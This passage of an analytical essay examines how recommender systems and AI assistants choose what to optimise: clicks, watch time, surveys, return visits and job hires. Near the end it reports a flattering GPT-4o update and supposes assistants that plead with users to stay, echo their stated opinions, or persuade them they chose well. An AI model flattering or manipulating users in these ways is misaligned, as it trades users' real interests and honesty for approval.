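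Another objection is that an on-off switch doesn't suit most complaints. The woman wants to stop seeing posts about illness but keep getting recommendations, which bring her recipes from cooks she has never heard of. Under the Australian scheme she could have both the recipes and the illness posts, or neither. Switching off would also leave her following any accounts the algorithm had led her to, which is probably why turning the algorithm off on X changed so little. But the switch is easier to check than any written request. If a stranger's hospital diary turns up in a feed that should contain only accounts she follows, she will know the control has failed.

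## Can a system be built to serve users' goals instead of engagement?

Few people use a feed's controls, so the default ranking's objective matters more for most users. A company can supplement data on clicks and time spent by asking people what they valued, or by inferring it from the behaviour the company considers most reliable. In a few areas, such as job search, it can also find out whether people achieved their goals.

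### From clicks to satisfaction at YouTube

When YouTube started building its recommender in 2008, the system showed everybody the most popular videos. It later made personal recommendations and treated a click as a sign that the viewer would be satisfied. By 2011 YouTube's engineers had learned that people often clicked on a video without really watching it. A 2021 account by YouTube gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for highlights of a Wimbledon match and keeps landing on videos of people talking about it in their bedrooms. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the system, and views immediately fell by 20%.

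Watch time was also a flawed measure, because it could include hours that viewers considered wasted. Arab News reported in late 2017 that Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, worried that too many people felt this way about their nightly hours of sports highlights and make-up tutorials. In January 2017, YouTube began using a measure of satisfaction based on surveys of nearly 10% of its users. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-point scale, with "one of the best" at the top.

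By 2021 YouTube was measuring "valued watchtime", the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. This measure still counts minutes, so an hour-long cooking show rated four stars adds thirty times as much as a two-minute noodle recipe rated five.

These changes seem to have served users, since clicks rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, but they also suited YouTube's business. Gamba and colleagues note that longer sessions lead directly to more advertisements, and that YouTube made the 2012 change while trying to make its advertising profitable. The 20% fall in views is weak evidence that YouTube made a sacrifice for users, because longer viewing could make up for the lost clicks.

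The use of surveys is harder to explain by immediate revenue, but people disagree about how much the survey results count. Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's recommendations, told Tubefilter (2021) that satisfaction mattered most after responsibility. Mozilla argued that YouTube still put engagement ahead of people's well-being, and Arab News had reported that viewing time remained YouTube's main goal.

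These statements may conflict less than they seem to, because a company can "maximise" something at several levels. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, distinguish four:

- the goals of the whole company, such as daily users or revenue
- the results of long comparisons, usually over 6 to 12 months, with users who did not get a team's new features
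- the results of the one- or two-week tests that decide whether to launch a feature
- the ranking score itself

YouTube's current public description, *Recommendations*, lists satisfaction surveys alongside viewing, likes, dislikes and subscriptions, but gives no weights. Even if satisfaction had a large weight in the ranking score, YouTube could still launch only the changes that increase viewing time.

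### Predicting answers that nobody gave

A platform can ask about only a tiny share of the videos people watch. To use surveys in ranking, it has to predict the missing answers:

1. It asks a random sample of users to rate particular videos.
2. It trains a model to predict those ratings from data about the video, the viewer and what the viewer did.
3. It keeps some of the ratings out of the training and compares the model's predictions with them.
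4. It predicts every user's rating of every candidate video and adds the prediction to the ranking score.

The woman whose friend has recovered may never have answered a survey. But if people with similar histories give low ratings to the tenth video about an illness, the model can predict that she would too, even if she is likely to watch it to the end.

One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, which means they account for only 4% of the variation. Even predictions this rough can help when there are many videos to choose from. If the answers follow a bell curve and the feed picks the 10% of videos with the highest predictions, the real answers for those videos will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean.

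The check in step 3 covers only people who answered. Someone who closes every survey because she is annoyed with the app may have different opinions, and the held-back ratings would not reveal the model's errors about her. Several platforms found that a single model worked better for some subjects and users than for others, so a platform may need extra surveys on politics, for example, even if its model predicts ratings of cat videos well.

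The wording of survey questions also matters. On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything below four, and "worth your time" is such a low standard that it hardly separates good posts from excellent ones. YouTube therefore tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three positive options in between. People also answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry.

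Users can game surveys less easily than buttons, because they can't choose when the platform will ask them. But the company chooses the question. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its existing measures of misinformation. Reducing misinformation may be a good aim, but a company that picks a question for the answers it will produce is following its own judgement more than its users' wishes.

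Ranking videos only by viewer satisfaction can spread misinformation. If someone rates a video claiming the moon landing was faked as one of the best they saw that week, the system may recommend it to more people. YouTube now demotes such videos even when their viewers rate them highly. This overrides what those viewers want, but part of the argument for doing so is that the videos can harm other people, which a satisfaction survey doesn't measure.

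### Inferring value from one trusted signal

A platform can estimate what users value without surveying them if it has one signal whose meaning it trusts. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used Twitter's "See less often" button as that signal. They assumed that nobody presses it on something they value, then used the rare presses to estimate how strongly more common actions indicate value. They applied the method to three days of data on Twitter's recommended notifications, covering millions of users.

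A system can use rare presses of the button to estimate how likely users are to value the notifications they open or reply to. Suppose people press it on 4% of the opened notifications that they don't value, and never on the ones they do. If they press it on 1.4% of all opened notifications, then 1.4/4, or 35%, were unwanted, so there is a 65% chance that a user values a notification they open. If they press it on 0.28% of the notifications they replied to, 7% of those were unwanted, so the chance rises to 93% for a notification that gets a reply.

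The 4% in this example is hard to estimate because nobody observes which notifications people don't value. Milli and colleagues estimated it using notifications that Twitter had sent at random. They assumed that users valued none of these and half of the ones the algorithm chose. They could then use the open rate for random notifications as the open rate for unwanted ones.

They also had to specify which actions lead to others. People often open a notification to find out what it is before they press "See less often", so a model that ignores this treats opening as a sign of dislike. The table shows the estimated chance that a user values a notification, given one action. The chance is 0.50 without any information.

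| Action | Ignoring that people look first | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on it in the app | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watching the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Following the link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replying | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The full model can also account for combinations of actions, which a weighted sum can't. A long stay in the app indicates a 91% chance of value if the user opened the app from the notification. If the user was already in the app when they clicked the notification, the chance is only 64%, since the notification may have had little to do with the long stay.

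The results depend heavily on the assumptions. People surely value some random notifications. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people would click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value, and the method would overestimate how much clicks indicate value. The trusted signal can also be misleading. During her friend's illness, the woman might have valued a diary but still pressed "See less often" because one a day was enough.

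The high figure for replies is also suspect. Milli and colleagues point out that people sometimes reply because they are angry. If angry people reply instead of pressing the button, the method counts their anger as value. The researchers judged the estimates by whether their order looked reasonable. They suggested comparing the estimates with survey answers, which would be a stronger test, but did not report doing so.

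One advantage is that engineers can re-estimate the model as habits change, whereas hand-set weights would stay wrong until somebody noticed. For instance, watching a video presumably became a weaker sign of interest when Twitter began to play videos automatically.

### Return visits and the problem of habit

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues propose inferring how much people value content from when they come back. An impulse may bring someone back within hours, but its effect should fade quickly, while useful content should keep bringing them back for longer.

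A simple version of the idea adds two fading effects to a user's usual rate of visits:

extra visits per day = i × 2^(−t/0.5) + v × 2^(−t/10)

Here *t* is the number of days since the user watched something, *i* is the strength of the impulse, which halves every half-day, and *v* is the lasting value, which halves every ten days. Suppose videos about a celebrity feud have *i* = 1 and *v* = 0, while cooking videos have *i* = 0 and *v* = 0.2. In the first day, the feud videos bring 0.54 extra visits and the cooking videos 0.19, so a one-day test would pick the feud videos. Over a month, the feud videos bring 0.7 and the cooking videos 2.5.

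In real data, the engineers don't know *i*, *v* or how fast they fade, so they have to estimate these from the dates of many people's visits and what each person watched beforehand. They can then rank videos by *v* alone.

This method works only if the things people value keep affecting their use after impulses have faded. Habits break that assumption because they also have lasting effects. Allcott and colleagues found that using social media now raises use weeks later, and the method would count that habit as value whether or not the person benefits. Notifications and friends on the platform also bring people back. To separate habit from value, researchers could interrupt some people's use for a few weeks, then ask everyone whether they wanted to return and compare their answers with their behavior.

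Good recommendations can also reduce visits. Someone who finds a reliable noodle recipe may not need another for months. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) models a related problem in which useful content makes people return more often but long use wears out their interest. In this model, a platform can gain from suggesting breaks. The platform still aims for long-term engagement, so it would suggest a break that increases later use, but not one that leads someone to leave happily for good.

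### What better signals cost a platform

Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms and several research institutions. They agree that ranking by predicted engagement retains more users than chronological order. But platforms that also consider quality can sometimes retain even more.

Facebook removed some quality signals, including those that demote clickbait and pages full of advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% within three weeks, recovered within three months and then rose above that of the comparison group. A launch test of one or two weeks would have favoured removing Facebook's quality signals and leaving YouTube's tabloid-style videos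 in place.

Other Facebook experiments show that survey-like signals can improve what people see. Adding predictions of light negative feedback, such as clicking the X to close a post, raised a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. In a 15-day test, ranking political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers reduced views of misinformation by 12%. The review gives no retention figures for these experiments. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

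There are also reasons for some caution about the sources. Many of the authors work or have worked for platforms, much of the public evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents, and the review is from 2024. Companies may also be more willing to discuss experiments in which quality was good for business.

The effects on people's lives are much harder to detect. Changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An experiment needs about 6,300 survey answers per group for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after changing its feed to favour "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in well-being compared with a group that had gone six months without the change.

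Narrower goals have worked better. One platform said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but found it quite difficult to improve their general well-being. In an Instagram study, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not affect overall well-being. A company can therefore make progress on specific complaints, but it would struggle to prove that its feed makes people happier.

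### A job people like and a job they can get

Job recommendations are easier to judge because the user has a clear goal, and achieving it leaves a record outside the platform. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with France's public employment service, which, unlike a video platform, succeeds when people no longer need it.

The system had two ways to rank vacancies. One compared each vacancy with the occupation, skills, pay, location and other criteria the person gave. The other used a neural network trained on past hires, so it mainly reflected the chance of getting the job. The two rankings were very different. On average, the hiring model's top vacancy ranked 2,027th by the person's criteria, and the vacancy that best matched those criteria ranked 4,403rd in the hiring model.

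An invented example shows why neither ranking is enough. Each application costs the job seeker 2 units of effort and disappointment.

| Vacancy | Gain if hired | Chance of being hired | Average gain from applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 100 | 1% | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Easy to get | 6 | 50% | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| In between | 40 | 20% | 8 − 2 = 6 |

Ranking jobs by how much the person likes them puts the dream job first and wastes an application, while ranking them by the chance of being hired puts the dullest job first. A log of past applications doesn't give the right order either, because a sensible job seeker would apply for both of the other jobs, and the log would not show that one is worth six times as much as the other.

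Bied and colleagues derive a score that combines the two sides and that a service can calculate from data it already has:

score = p × (−ln(1 − a))

Here *a* is the chance that the person applies for the job and *p* is the chance that they are hired if they apply. If *a* is 0.01, the part in brackets is also about 0.01, and the score is close to the chance that the recommendation leads to a hire. If *a* is 0.8, the part in brackets is 1.6, so the score gives extra weight to jobs that people find very attractive.

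In March 2022, researchers emailed invitations to 102,314 job seekers, and 18,947 took part. Each saw ten vacancies chosen by one of five randomly assigned methods. Some methods combined hiring prospects with the person's own criteria. The best of these started with a pool of suitable vacancies, kept the half with the best hiring prospects, and ranked those by the person's criteria. People gave its vacancies the highest ratings and clicked on them about 15% more often than on vacancies chosen by the criteria alone. Only three people were hired through the recommendations, too few to compare the methods on hiring.

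The second experiment, in June 2023, invited 150,000 people, and 30,973 took part. It added one model that predicted applications and another that used those predictions and the person's criteria to predict hires. Each led to about twice as many applications as the criteria alone. A further mixture roughly tripled the hiring rate, but from only 0.42 hires per thousand recommendations, and the difference was marginally significant.

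Because hires were rare, Bied and colleagues used the experiments to estimate *p* and *a*, then compared all the methods by the combined score. The model that used criteria, applications and hires came very close to the best possible result. The model that only predicted applications did nearly as well, so relying on behaviour would have done little harm in this case. That may not hold where people apply for a large share of the jobs they see.

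The researchers calculated the best possible result with the same model, so the comparison can't reveal a mistake in what the model counts as a good job. Neither experiment had a control group without recommendations, so they don't show that the emails helped anyone find work sooner. The score also doesn't account for competition. If the service sends the same vacancy to a thousand people, each person's chance of getting it falls. A hire is only part of the goal, since the person may hate the job and leave within a month.

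### What assistant makers say they optimise for

OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and wants people to leave having done what they came for. Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user is, so that people return because Claude does them good and not out of compulsion.

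The four levels that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish also apply here. A company could leave time spent out of its training rewards and still choose between versions of an assistant by how many users return, or set staff a target for daily users. OpenAI counted return visits in favour of the flattering GPT-4o update and later set a goal for daily users. Both are consistent with its statement about time, which doesn't cover return visits or daily users.

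Outsiders can test an assistant by saying goodbye to see whether it pleads with them to stay, or by asking the same question with and without stating an opinion to see whether the answer changes. But they can't tell from the answers how much approval counted in training, or which measure decided a launch. Two assistants could give the same flattering answer, one because its company rewards approval and the other because its company failed to notice the flattery. A useful disclosure would therefore state, for each release, which measures decided the launch and what the company would have done if those measures had conflicted.

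### Training for results that come later

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer at least one assistant mode trained for people's long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. The training would count results such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. The paper cites a study in which people readily followed an assistant's personal advice but were no better off for it.

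Such training is difficult because the results come late. Suppose the woman talks to an assistant sixty times in a month about whether to change jobs, then changes jobs and later reports that she regrets it. It is hard to tell which of the sixty conversations contributed to her regret, and the cause may have been her new manager. A thumbs up arrives within seconds and applies to a single reply, so training tends to rely on these ratings even if everyone involved cares more about whether users regret their decisions.

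A developer could borrow YouTube's method by surveying a random sample of users a month later, then training a model to predict their answers from their conversations. This would provide a signal for every conversation, but it would also reintroduce the weaknesses of surveys. An assistant trained hard to minimize predicted regret might learn to persuade people that they had chosen well. The developer would need outcomes that the assistant can't produce through persuasion alone, such as whether users finished a course or repaid a debt. For a coding task, the developer can run the software, though working software may still not be what the user needed.

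The obvious objection is that such an assistant would be paternalistic. A person who asks for help with a resignation letter may not want to discuss whether to resign. Anderson and colleagues answer this objection by letting users choose a role for the assistant. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them. The assistant would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule them. Letting users choose solves much of the problem, but the people who most need to be challenged may prefer the concierge.

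Many others would never choose. Meta found that only 0.72% of people hid Instagram like counts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. A well-being mode that users have to find in the settings could reach about as few. Making it the default would reach far more people, including many who never asked for a coach. A company could instead ask everyone to choose a role when they first bring up a personal decision.

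The mode could also cost the company money. Anderson and colleagues note that companies that charge by use or aim for retention gain from further conversation even when the user would be better off with less. An employment service has done its work when it finds someone a job, but a coach that helps someone make a decision and stop asking about it loses business.

Users' goals also change, sometimes because of the system, as Lerman warns. Someone might start out wanting to repair a friendship but, after a month of advice, want to end it. If they were content with that, a survey at the end would record a success. To find out whether the assistant had changed the goal, a developer would have to ask people what they wanted before they started, randomly assign them to different assistants, and compare how the groups' goals changed.
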